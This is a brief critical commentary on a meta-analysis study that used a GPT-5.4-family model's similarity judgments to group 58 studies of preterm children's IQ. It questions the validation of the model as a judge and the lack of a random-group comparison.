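*Learning study similarity to investigate heterogeneity in meta-analysis* (Panagiotopoulou, Binder and Evrenoglou, 2026) uses a language model's similarity choices to investigate why the results of 58 studies varied so much. The studies compared the IQ of children born very early with that of children born at full term. A model from the GPT-5.4 family chose which of two studies was more like a third in its patients and methods. From 1,160 of these choices, the researchers built a map of the studies and divided it into three groups. The variance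 between the studies' true effects was 0.11 across all 58 studies. Within the groups, it was 0.06 (in a group of 15 studies), 0.11 and 0.15.

The researchers checked the judge by reading a sample of its explanations, which they found reasonable. But a judge can give a plausible reason for choosing either candidate, so a better test would be to have specialists make the same choices without seeing the judge's answers. The map fits more than 90% of the judge's choices, and repeating the analysis with other subsets of those choices gave similar groups, but the choices could be consistent and still be wrong.

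The lower variance in one group is some evidence that the groups are meaningful, since the judge chose by the studies' characteristics. However, random groups would also differ in variance, and the researchers don't report how the judge's groups compare with random ones. In IDEAlign's proposed use, experts read the comments that a judge flags and can catch its mistakes, whereas here the judge's choices determine which studies the researchers analyse together.
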